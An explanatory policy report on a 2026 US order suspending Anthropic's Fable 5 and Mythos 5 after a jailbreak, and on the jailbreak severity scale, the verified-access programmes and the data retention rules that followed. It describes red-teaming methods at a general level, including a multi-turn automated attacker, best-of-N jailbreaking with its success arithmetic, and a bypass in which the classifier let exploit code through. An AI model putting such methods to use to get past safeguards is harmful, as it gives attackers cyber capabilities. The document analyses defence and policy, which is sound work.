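In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams. When nobody tried to evade them, the classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive skill. An outside partner sent single requests for help with planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable complied with none of them. The result is good, but the test was limited because a developer can prepare for public techniques and a real attacker wouldn't stop after one message.

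Anthropic's automated attacker was more persistent. It had 400 turns to complete a short offensive task and could restart or go back whenever the system blocked it. Anthropic reports that Fable resisted it better than its earlier public models did. Most of the tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic says it had not yet seen successful jailbreaks on more realistic tasks, which suggests that the attacker sometimes succeeded on the simple ones.

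An outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Professional red-teaming organisations didn't find one for long agentic tasks either, but Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. The institute had already reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so its progress was a reason to expect that one would eventually be found.

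Anthropic distinguishes three grades of jailbreak:

- A minor jailbreak gets past the classifier but reaches only requests in the safety margin or ambiguous ones. For example, a user might get Fable to point out a flaw that any scanner would find.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, such as writing exploits for one type of bug.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours, so the attacker can use it again at each stage of an attack.

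Anthropic expected people to find many minor jailbreaks, some narrow harmful ones, and probably a universal one eventually. The Amazon finding is compatible with the bounty result because 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak is little evidence of how many minor ones exist.

### The order and the suspension

Amazon sells Claude through its cloud service and was one of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing. Its researchers reported a prompting method that got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government then learned of the report.

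Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter cited national security authorities but didn't explain the specific concern. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

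American export rules have long treated releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, which may explain why the order covered foreigners living in the United States. To comply without a shutdown, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of every user, including each employee of its business customers. It had no reliable way to check this in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

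The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for companies, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models. It advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed a way to determine users' nationality.

The order covered Mythos 5 even though the report concerned Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's approved partners already used Mythos with the cyber safeguards lifted, so a way around Fable's classifier gave them nothing new. Mythos also returned before Fable. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that on June 26 the government approved Mythos's return to a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Checking who works at a few known organisations is much easier than checking everyone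 who uses a public app.

The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable returned to Anthropic's own products worldwide on July 1, with other companies' cloud platforms to follow.

### How dangerous was the finding?

Anthropic's main defence was that other models could do the same things. On the evening of the order, it said that the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. After two weeks of work with the government and Amazon, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable.

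Anthropic also tried to reproduce the one exploit demonstration, and every model it tested succeeded. The eight it named included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model it had used to build one of its own safety classifiers. They also included Kimi, a Chinese company's model, which is awkward for the government because the order kept foreigners from getting help from Fable that Kimi could also give them.

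This is strong evidence that the particular outputs in Amazon's report were harmless, but it leaves some doubt about the technique. If Fable and Opus found the same five flaws, Fable gave the attacker no advantage on those five, but the same technique might still have uncovered a sixth that only Fable could find. Ruling that out would require testing the technique on targets where Fable clearly outperforms other models, and Anthropic's account includes no such test. The account also omits how many attempts the weaker models needed and what hints they received. A model can find a flaw much more easily if it has been told which part of the program to examine.

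The exploit code is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of the finding as a borderline case involving only routine defensive work. Anthropic's own list puts writing exploits in the high-risk group that the classifier was supposed to block, so the classifier failed here. Anthropic called the jailbreak minor because the output was of little use to an attacker, not because it would have allowed the request.

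The government had some reason to be cautious. Anthropic itself said the underlying model could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and the public version was safe only if its safeguards held. By the third day, outsiders had got past one of those safeguards, and British testers were part of the way to a universal jailbreak. An official who learned this on a Friday afternoon couldn't know how serious the bypass was. If it was serious, attackers could spend the weekend finding unknown flaws in hospital or bank software, and they would still know about those flaws after the model was shut down.

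That is a good argument for pausing for a few days while experts test the technique. It is a much weaker argument for an 18-day pause, because Anthropic had offered its first comparison with other models on the day of the order, and government experts could have repeated it quickly. The government may have had evidence that it didn't make public, but Anthropic said that by the evening of the order the government had given it only verbal evidence of one potential narrow jailbreak.

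An export control was also an odd remedy for a jailbreak, because an American criminal could use the technique as easily as a foreign one. Even if Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, the order would have cut off foreign programmers who had no interest in hacking while American criminals kept their access.

Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to such jailbreaks, so the same standard would block nearly all new frontier model releases. Later evidence gives this argument some support. The research organisation FAR.AI measured what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Fable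 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while those on either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro could be defeated for less than $300. But a cheap jailbreak matters less when the model is less capable, so a regulator could reasonably hold Fable to a stricter standard than a weaker model.

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent, fair legal process based on technical facts. By June 15, cybersecurity experts were urging the government to lift the ban, according to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine. Companies that had begun using Fable or Mythos to find flaws in their own software lost that help, while an attacker could switch to another model.

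### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier to target the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that anything the model may reveal in the other cases isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to the technique as Amazon described it, so a variation might get past the classifier more often.

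The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Debugging is in the benign group, which Anthropic doesn't want to block at all. Each false positive interrupts a programmer and moves the work to Opus 4.8.

If Anthropic was right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, those interruptions added very little safety, and the main benefit of the fix was probably helping to end the ban. If the technique would also have worked on flaws that only Fable could find, the fix improved safety much more, but "minor" was the wrong grade for the jailbreak.

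### Government testing of the safeguards

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for testing frontier models, tested both the original safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but it gives no test results to support this. If CAISI did think highly of the original safeguards, a general weakness in them is unlikely to have prompted the order. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which also administers most US export controls on commercial technology.

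The government had also helped red-team Fable's safeguards before the launch, along with the British institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams. Together they spent thousands of hours on the testing.

After the ban, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. Anthropic's technical staff will help the government's testers. The company will also report significant jailbreaks, hand over the resulting fixes for independent testing, and provide computing power for the government's work. Access to the safeguards is important because testing the model alone would have confirmed only that Mythos 5 is good at hacking, not whether Fable's classifier would stop a member of the public from using that ability.

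These commitments are voluntary and don't settle what kind of finding would justify another order. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities but decided not to release it publicly. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the government would treat a case like Amazon's differently today.

### What Fable 5.1 allows

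Anthropic loosened the cyber safeguards when it released Fable 5.1 on September 1. The new model let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, as Opus 5 already did. Less than three months after the order, ordinary customers could get most of what Amazon's researchers had needed a jailbreak to obtain. Anthropic still blocked requests to write exploits.

For source code, the change appears to drop the difficult distinction between flaws that other models can find and flaws that only Fable can find. That makes classification easier and helps companies check their own programs. But much software is open source, so attackers can read its code too. Protection now depends more on stopping people from turning the flaws they find into working attacks.

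Anthropic says the updated safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, although they still trigger more readily than those on Opus 5. Fable 5 launched on June 9, before the fix for Amazon's technique made false positives more common, so the improvement over July's classifier is probably larger. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than Fable 5. Each request the classifier misses is more dangerous with a more capable model, so there is a limit to how far the company can relax the classifier, even as its accuracy improves.

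### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

When Anthropic announced Fable's return, it also proposed a common way to grade jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the proposal is explicitly modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Security teams use those ratings to decide which flaws to fix first.

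The draft that Anthropic published in July scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work. The score falls if many of the answers are wrong and it takes an expert to pick out the good ones.
- **Breadth** is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
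- **Ease of weaponization** is how little work and skill with language models it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A published jailbreak gets the full score, while one that took specialists months to find, or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, gets 0.

The four scores are added and the total is converted into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A technique that is twice as useful and works on three times as many targets is roughly six times as dangerous, so the risk factors should be multiplied. Adding the scores does this if each additional point means that a factor is a few times larger, because log(a × b) = log a + log b.

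Adding up the scores can also give the same total to jailbreaks that differ in important ways. One that scores 4, 0, 1 and 0 on the four criteria might give an expert a devastating attack on a single system, while one that scores 2, 1, 1 and 1 offers moderate help with several. Graders may therefore raise the calculated level, but never lower it. They may raise it, for example, when a narrow technique reveals a critical flaw in widely used software or when no fix is likely soon.

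Capability gain has a special role. If it is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or widely known it may be. Here is how the Amazon finding would probably score on what Anthropic has disclosed:

| Criterion | Evidence | Probable score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws and reproduced the exploit demonstration | 0 |
| Breadth | The technique revealed several flaws and produced exploit code for one | Above 0, but probably low |
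| Ease of weaponization | The report contained one demonstration, and Anthropic mentions no complete attack | Uncertain |
| Discoverability | Few people knew the technique at first, but Amazon had found it by the third day after launch | Low to moderate |

The first row alone makes the finding CJS-0. The other three rows would matter only if the technique worked on flaws that other models can't find. Capability gain might then be 3 or 4, and the same jailbreak could rate much higher. The draft describes capability gain as what a successful jailbreak gives an attacker, so a careful grader should test the technique on difficult targets before giving it a 0. If graders used only the examples in the first report, a developer would get a lower score whenever the researchers happened to choose easy ones.

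The score also depends on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in widely used Java software. The flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it then, when no other tool could find it, would have received a high score. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would score 0 for capability gain. A CVSS base score, by contrast, does not change as attackers' tools improve.

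Scoring a jailbreak against current tools makes sense for a developer deciding how quickly to respond, because blocking something attackers can get elsewhere prevents little harm. But every capable model with public weights raises the baseline. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is good at writing exploits, so a Fable jailbreak that produced exploits of similar quality would score lower after Kimi's release than before. Because scores would fall as attackers became better equipped, a run of low scores would not show that cyberattacks are becoming less dangerous.

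In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, describes it as similar to CVSS, with grades for capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These closely match the first three criteria in Anthropic's draft, so the forum probably developed its proposal from that draft. A scale shared by several competitors would be harder for one company to skew in its own favour, although companies that sell models would still write the rules.

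Any such scale also needs people to report what they find. After the ban, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It pays nothing, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes it as unusually open. Researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement, may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and can alert other developers whose models have the same weakness. The programme doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons. Most AI developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes entirely.

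## Access for verified security and biology researchers

A penetration tester and a thief can send a model the same request for a program that breaks into a bank's login server. The tester has the bank's permission, but the thief can claim to have it too. Even a more accurate classifier couldn't tell them apart, because nothing in the conversation proves who has permission. Developers therefore offer verified access, in which they check who users are and what work they do, and relax some safeguards for those who pass.

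A hypothetical example shows what such a check can achieve. Suppose 2% of the people who ask for exploits are attackers, and the check rejects 95% of the attackers while approving 80% of the legitimate testers. The attackers' share of approved users is then

(0.02 × 0.05) / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.80) ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13%, roughly a sixteenth of what it was. But an attacker who gets through now has a less restricted model. If that makes him sixteen times as dangerous, an approved user poses as much risk on average as an unchecked user did before. The check has also turned away a fifth of the honest testers. A developer therefore still needs to watch approved accounts and limit what they can do.

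Biosecurity experts outside the AI companies recommend the same approach. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) that developers sort their tools into risk tiers and check that each tier's users are legitimate. It argues that offering a tool through an API, with oversight, can widen access while keeping use responsible.

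### From selected partners to open applications

Anthropic was already exempting some users from its classifiers in May 2025. Its staff vetted each user by hand, considering whether the user's organisation was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and had good information security. Manual vetting can work for a few laboratories, but probably not for thousands of security teams.

Project Glasswing, which began on April 7, 2026, was also for partners that Anthropic selected. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft were among the companies that got Claude Mythos Preview before any public release, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*. Anthropic wanted to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers had models of similar ability, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*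 (2026). On June 2 the company added 150 organisations, including some in power, water, healthcare and communications, to the original 50 or so. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access.

Security teams outside Glasswing could apply to the Cyber Verification Program (CVP), which opened in mid-April. The first version was free and had a single level of access, which relaxed safeguards only on Opus and Sonnet models, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*. Anthropic told one applicant in an approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), that it would no longer block basic penetration testing, red-teaming and bug bounty work by default. One researcher reported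 on their software security site, AppSec Santa (2026), that they ran into a block one morning and had Anthropic's approval that afternoon.

Opening Mythos to applicants took longer. In June the company wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that, to its knowledge, no AI developer had yet built safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of the model's cyber capabilities. It described making safeguards both strong and precise as a major challenge. The safeguards on Fable 5, released a week after the expansion, were strong but imprecise, so professional defenders often got a weaker model.

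In August Anthropic began giving more defenders the results of Mythos without direct access to the model. Enterprise customers can have Mythos scan their code through a product called Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. Anthropic argues that users have much less chance to steer a model towards something harmful if they receive only a patch or an alert than if they can keep prompting it directly. This is right about exploits, since the user can't ask the scanner to write one. But although the product is meant for code the customer owns, someone who uploaded another project's open-source code might get a useful list of its weaknesses.

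Anthropic opened Mythos to applicants on October 6, when it divided the Cyber Verification Program into three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Glasswing's members are moving to the highest tier and don't need new approval for current models.

Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws by June, according to Tolomia (2026) in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*. In *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use*, the blogger claudenews (2026) cites 129,000 findings of all kinds that the partners had verified by October, but notes that verified flaws are not necessarily fixed. Anthropic (2026) conceded in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Attackers can exploit a flaw until someone fixes it, so access to a better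 tool for finding flaws helps only as fast as defenders can fix them.

### What each tier allows

The current terms, from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), are as follows:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real | Penetration testing, imitating known attackers, developing exploits and other offensive tools | Penetration testing and red-teaming of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
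| Intended users | Security staff, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, bug bounty hunters | Testing firms and in-house red teams | Teams that test systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security controls | Multi-factor authentication, new API keys at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant authentication, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | The Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
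| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer because of high demand | None |

Every tier includes the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Fable is not included, but approved users lose nothing because Mythos has the same weights. The programme relaxes only the cyber safeguards, so the full biology block still applies to a security engineer with the highest tier. Anthropic also warns that its classifiers may still block some work that a tier allows.

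Some activities remain off limits to everyone: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system so that it stops responding), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious purpose. A company that wants to test whether its own website would survive a flood of traffic presumably has to do so some other way.

The US government takes part in reviewing every application for Specialized Access. An applicant must show that it has permission to test the systems in question and describe what it can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify, and Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to need only Defense Access.

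### How a small testing firm would apply

A nine-person firm that tests the networks of shops and law offices, for example, would need Red Team Access to have Claude write exploits.

The firm may first have to change its subscription, because companies on Anthropic's Team plan can get only Defense Access. One of its administrators then applies on behalf of the whole firm, giving its legal name, address and registration number. The administrator must show a physical identity document and may have to take a live selfie. According to its *Identity verification* page, Anthropic rejects photocopies and digital IDs and has Persona, an outside identity-checking company, store the images.

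Next the firm has to show that it really does this work. Any one of four credentials is enough:

- a recent credit for a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws
- the authority to assign new entries in that catalogue
- full membership in FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams
- a testing accreditation, such as the one from the industry body CREST.

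A young firm that has none of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates in offensive security, and a recent client reference, test report or statement of work. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry entry, and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

Most of this evidence shows skill more than honesty. A criminal could discover a flaw, report it and receive a CVE credit, and hacking certificates show technical ability. The year-old registration and the client reference are better evidence of honesty, because a criminal group would have to run something close to a real business to get them. That would probably deter an ordinary fraudster, but a government's hacking unit would have the resources to do it.

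The firm must also attest to its security controls. The instructions on API keys, the passwords that programs use, are confusing. Red Team applicants are asked to replace their keys at least every seven days, but a firm that uses Claude through the API must later turn those keys off before the access works.

While it waits for a decision, the firm can use Defense Access if it qualifies. Once the firm is approved, its administrator assigns the access to a separate workspace and adds the testers, who must belong to the team named in the application. A firm of nine is well under the limit of 75, but a large company has to be careful because every administrator counts towards the limit. If a company exceeds it, all its workspaces lose access until the number comes down.

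By default, Anthropic's approval covers only security work on an organisation's own code, products and systems, along with independent bug bounty research. A testing firm that wants to use its access for clients has to apply again, usually as a "managed service". Its staff must operate Claude themselves, and clients may receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed, such as a report. A company officer has to sign off on the arrangement. Anthropic aims to decide on this second application within about a week, so the two reviews would take about three weeks in total if both met their targets and the firm did them one after the other. Serving clients without this approval is grounds for removal from the programme.

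The firm might later build a scanner that clients run themselves. Anthropic was not yet accepting applications for such products in early October, but it now accepts them for defensive tools if clients can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. The firm still can't offer a security chatbot that clients prompt directly, because a client could use the firm's approval to make requests that Anthropic would never have approved for that client. If a power company hired the firm to attack its control systems, the firm would need Specialized Access first.

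### The programmes for biologists

Anthropic took longer to relax its safeguards for biologists. In late August, its *Expanding support for scientists* announced that the first participants had enrolled in a programme for Mythos-class models, while other professional biologists and chemists still had to use Opus. The programme became the Life Sciences Verification Program (LSVP), which Anthropic developed with the US government. Approved professionals get Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology work. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, all other safeguards stay in place, so a laboratory that also wanted to test its own network for weaknesses would presumably have to join the CVP.

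In security, permission is a fairly clear way to tell legitimate work from misuse. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems has approved each test in advance, and the same attack without that approval is usually a crime. Biology has no equivalent, because nobody can consent on behalf of everyone a pathogen might infect. A developer instead has to judge whether the laboratory is competent, secure and properly supervised, and whether the research is worth the risk. This may be one reason the biology programmes opened later and more cautiously.

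OpenAI has a similar programme, in which it also assesses mainly institutions. OpenAI's *Life science research special access program* describes it as open to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI reviews their biosafety, security controls and intended use, then lets its models give more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, though some blocks remain. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for legitimate researchers. A biologist whose university has no agreement will still face that friction, however good her own record is.

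### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, two months before Project Glasswing. The program began with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove that they work as defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Companies can request access for a whole team. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model for security work, it restricted access to verified defenders. OpenAI's *Accelerating cyber defense ecosystem* lists US Bank and the security company Zscaler among the participants. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the American and British government testers.

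Individuals must pass a government ID check. Since September 1 they also need a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential protected by a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members who don't set one up have only standard access to ChatGPT. For companies, OpenAI makes their application answers part of the contract, so a company that lied about its purpose would probably be in breach. That would give OpenAI a legal remedy as well as the power to close the account.

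The difference for a defender can be large, because GPT-6 Astra with standard access rarely completes a proof-of-concept exploit.

### Independent and foreign researchers

People who work alone find many security flaws. They can apply to the CVP, but only for Defense Access, which covers checking that a flaw is real but not developing exploits. The two are hard to separate, because a small exploit is often the most convincing way to show that a flaw is real. Claude may therefore block the last step of a bug bounty hunter's work but help an employee of a testing firm with the same step. OpenAI's tiers appear more open to individuals, since existing members can request a higher tier by providing more proof.

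Anthropic's rule has a rationale, because a company can issue managed devices, run background checks and dismiss someone who misuses the model, while an individual can only promise not to misuse it. Defense Access is also easy to get by comparison. It has a two-day target and requires only a paid plan, an identity check, a description of the work and basic account security. But an organisation that has been registered for a year and has two certified testers can get help that a researcher with twenty years of published discoveries can't. Anthropic could let such a researcher qualify for exploit development based on their public record and compensate with closer monitoring.

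Foreign organisations face obstacles that have little to do with their own conduct. When Anthropic first released Mythos 5.1, only a set of American organisations could use it. Under an October version of the programme's rules, Anthropic considers the legal environment an organisation works in, and an honest laboratory could fail on this criterion because of the country it is in. Anthropic also considers the risk that someone might divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to share its access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

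That caution is reasonable for the most dangerous capabilities, because a government that can order a company to hand over its login can get round any check of the company's intentions. The caution is less convincing for routine defence, because software from the excluded countries also runs elsewhere, and its flaws endanger everyone who uses it. Anthropic accepts foreign passports and national identity cards from individuals, so it evidently doesn't intend to restrict Defense Access to Americans. It says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad.

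### Stolen logins and dishonest insiders

An identity check establishes who applied for an account, but anyone who later steals the account gets its permissions. Verified accounts are also unusually attractive to thieves because they have looser safeguards.

The number of approved users matters a good deal here. If each login had an independent 0.1% chance of theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be

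1 − 0.999^25 ≈ 2.5%

for 25 users, 7.2% for 75 and 63% for 1,000. The limits on seats therefore reduce the risk most where the permitted work is most dangerous. Defense Access has no default limit, so a large company that gives it to thousands of employees should expect some thefts, and Anthropic has good reason to keep exploit development out of that tier.

The security controls are meant to make credentials harder to steal and less useful if stolen. Phishing-resistant authentication works only with the genuine website, so a fake login page can't capture anything a thief can reuse. Replacing an API key every seven days means a stolen key works for a week at most. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant authentication for Defense Access too, and will stop accepting long-lived keys. Anthropic says it was also paying outside firms in 2025 to watch public forums, black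 markets and other sources for leaked credentials.

None of this stops the rightful owner of an account from misusing it. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", as CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported. There were five such cases. A trained scientist could pass a check of her identity and qualifications and still do dangerous work, so developers have to keep monitoring approved users. This is why stored data features so heavily in both the CVP and criticism of it. *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), from the French trade publication LeMagIT, describes the programme as a trade in which specialists accept more surveillance in return for fewer filters.

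### Private companies as gatekeepers

These programmes give a few companies considerable power over who can do advanced research. claudenews objects that Anthropic decides what counts as responsible security work, but considers this unavoidable. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Losing access could be very costly for a testing firm that has built its business around Claude.

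Leaving the decision to companies may also protect the public too little. Gounder (2026), a physician who discussed the five biology cases in *Anthropic report*, objects that no law required Anthropic to block them. A company under commercial pressure could later approve applicants more freely, and a competitor could skip the checks.

In the companies' defence, someone has to decide who gets access. A developer that offered no verified access would have to either block penetration testers along with thieves or help both. Anthropic shares some decisions with the US government, at least for Specialized Access and the biology programme. This may not reassure foreign applicants, who then need the goodwill of both. Competition helps a little, because a researcher whom Anthropic rejects can try OpenAI or run a model with public weights, but these alternatives also limit how much a rejection can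 improve safety.

Outsiders can't yet judge how well Anthropic screens applicants, because its programme page gives target review times but no numbers for applications, approvals, rejections or removals for abuse. A high approval rate could mean that nearly all applicants are honest or that the checks are weak. It would be more informative to know how often Anthropic removes people it had approved, and how many rejected applicants succeed when they reapply with better evidence. Applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic describes no appeal to anyone outside the company.

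## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its most capable models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic announced in its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, that it would store all traffic on these models for 30 days, even when customers reached them through another company's cloud. It would do the same for later models of similar ability. Anthropic keeps this record of what people send and what the models answer so that it can detect misuse that a check at sign-up can't predict, whether by an approved user or by someone who has stolen that user's login.

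Anthropic calls the models under this rule Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes them as a substantial step up from earlier generations, which creates elevated risk if someone misuses them. In late November the list contained three versions of Fable and three of Mythos. Anthropic names the kinds of ability it considers, such as cybersecurity and scientific reasoning, but gives no test score that would put a model on the list, so customers can't predict whether the next Opus will be covered.

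### Who lost zero data retention

Some business customers have zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, under which Anthropic doesn't store prompts or outputs once it has returned the answer. Anthropic withdrew that option for Covered Models. The change affected organisations that used ZDR through Anthropic's API, its coding tool, or the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, nothing changed for consumers or for companies that used the ordinary chat app on an Enterprise plan, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

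Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a customer who uses a Covered Model agrees that the 30-day rule replaces any earlier ZDR commitment. The research firm Forrester warned its clients that there was no opt-out (*How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, 2026). But a customer with ZDR doesn't lose it by accident, because Anthropic's API rejects the customer's requests to Fable until an administrator turns on 30-day retention and accepts the terms (Anthropic's *API and data retention*). The administrator can do this for a single workspace, so a bank could let its programmers use Fable on routine code while its lawyers stay on Opus with ZDR.

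Lutkus (2026), a lawyer writing for a security vendor's site, claimed in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* that many organisations had wrongly assumed Anthropic wasn't storing their Fable prompts. This is hard to reconcile with Lutkus's own observation that the server refuses requests from organisations with zero data retention (ZDR). A more likely problem is that an administrator accepts the terms without asking the legal department.

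Even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR), Anthropic may keep for up to two years any conversations that its automated systems flag, and it must keep data when the law requires it. The new rule mainly extends retention to unflagged traffic, which is nearly all traffic.

### Where the logs are

The rule is the same on every platform, but different companies hold the data:

| Where the customer uses Fable | Who holds the logs | Who may review them |
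|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API, including Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon Web Services (AWS) | AWS staff |
| Google Cloud's Agent Platform | Google, in the region the customer chose | Google staff, for flagged prompts, with automated analysis by Google and the model's developer |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic |

Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from many developers, had never let Anthropic see customers' prompts before Fable. InfoQ (2026) credited that guarantee with getting Bedrock through companies' legal and security reviews. To use Fable at launch, customers had to choose a setting called "provider_data_share", and AWS told them that their data would then "leave AWS's data and security boundary". Analysts at Securosis complained that this made using Bedrock equivalent to buying from Anthropic directly, "with fewer features".

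*Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, Anthropic's help page from the week of the launch, said instead that data retained through Bedrock would stay in the customer's AWS environment. A compliance officer who read both companies' pages that week couldn't have known which was right.

AWS later replaced the setting with one that lets its own staff review the content and sends nothing to Anthropic. The new setting was in place by September 2, when an engineer tested Fable 5.1 for Classmethod's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). AWS's *Data retention* now states that Bedrock doesn't share content with model developers "today", even for customers who still have the old setting. It doesn't address whether any content reached Anthropic during the summer.

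If an AWS customer allows requests to be processed in whichever region has capacity, the logs stay in the region that processed them, which may be in another country. Microsoft offers Fable as an optional preview in Copilot, its assistant for office software, and warns Copilot customers that the model's developer controls the stored data and may process it outside their geographic area.

Google Cloud requires customers to enable sharing of Fable data with Anthropic, according to *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, part of its guide to abuse monitoring. But Anthropic says the data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's monitoring software runs inside that cloud.

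### What a single request can't show

Anthropic's classifiers check every request as it arrives, so the case for storing traffic depends on misuse that only shows up when someone compares many requests. Anthropic's first example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. If each variation has a 0.5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 400 succeeds is 1 − 0.995^400, or about 87%. A classifier that blocks 99.5% of attempts will therefore probably let this attacker through at least once, and each blocked attempt looks isolated when checked on its own.

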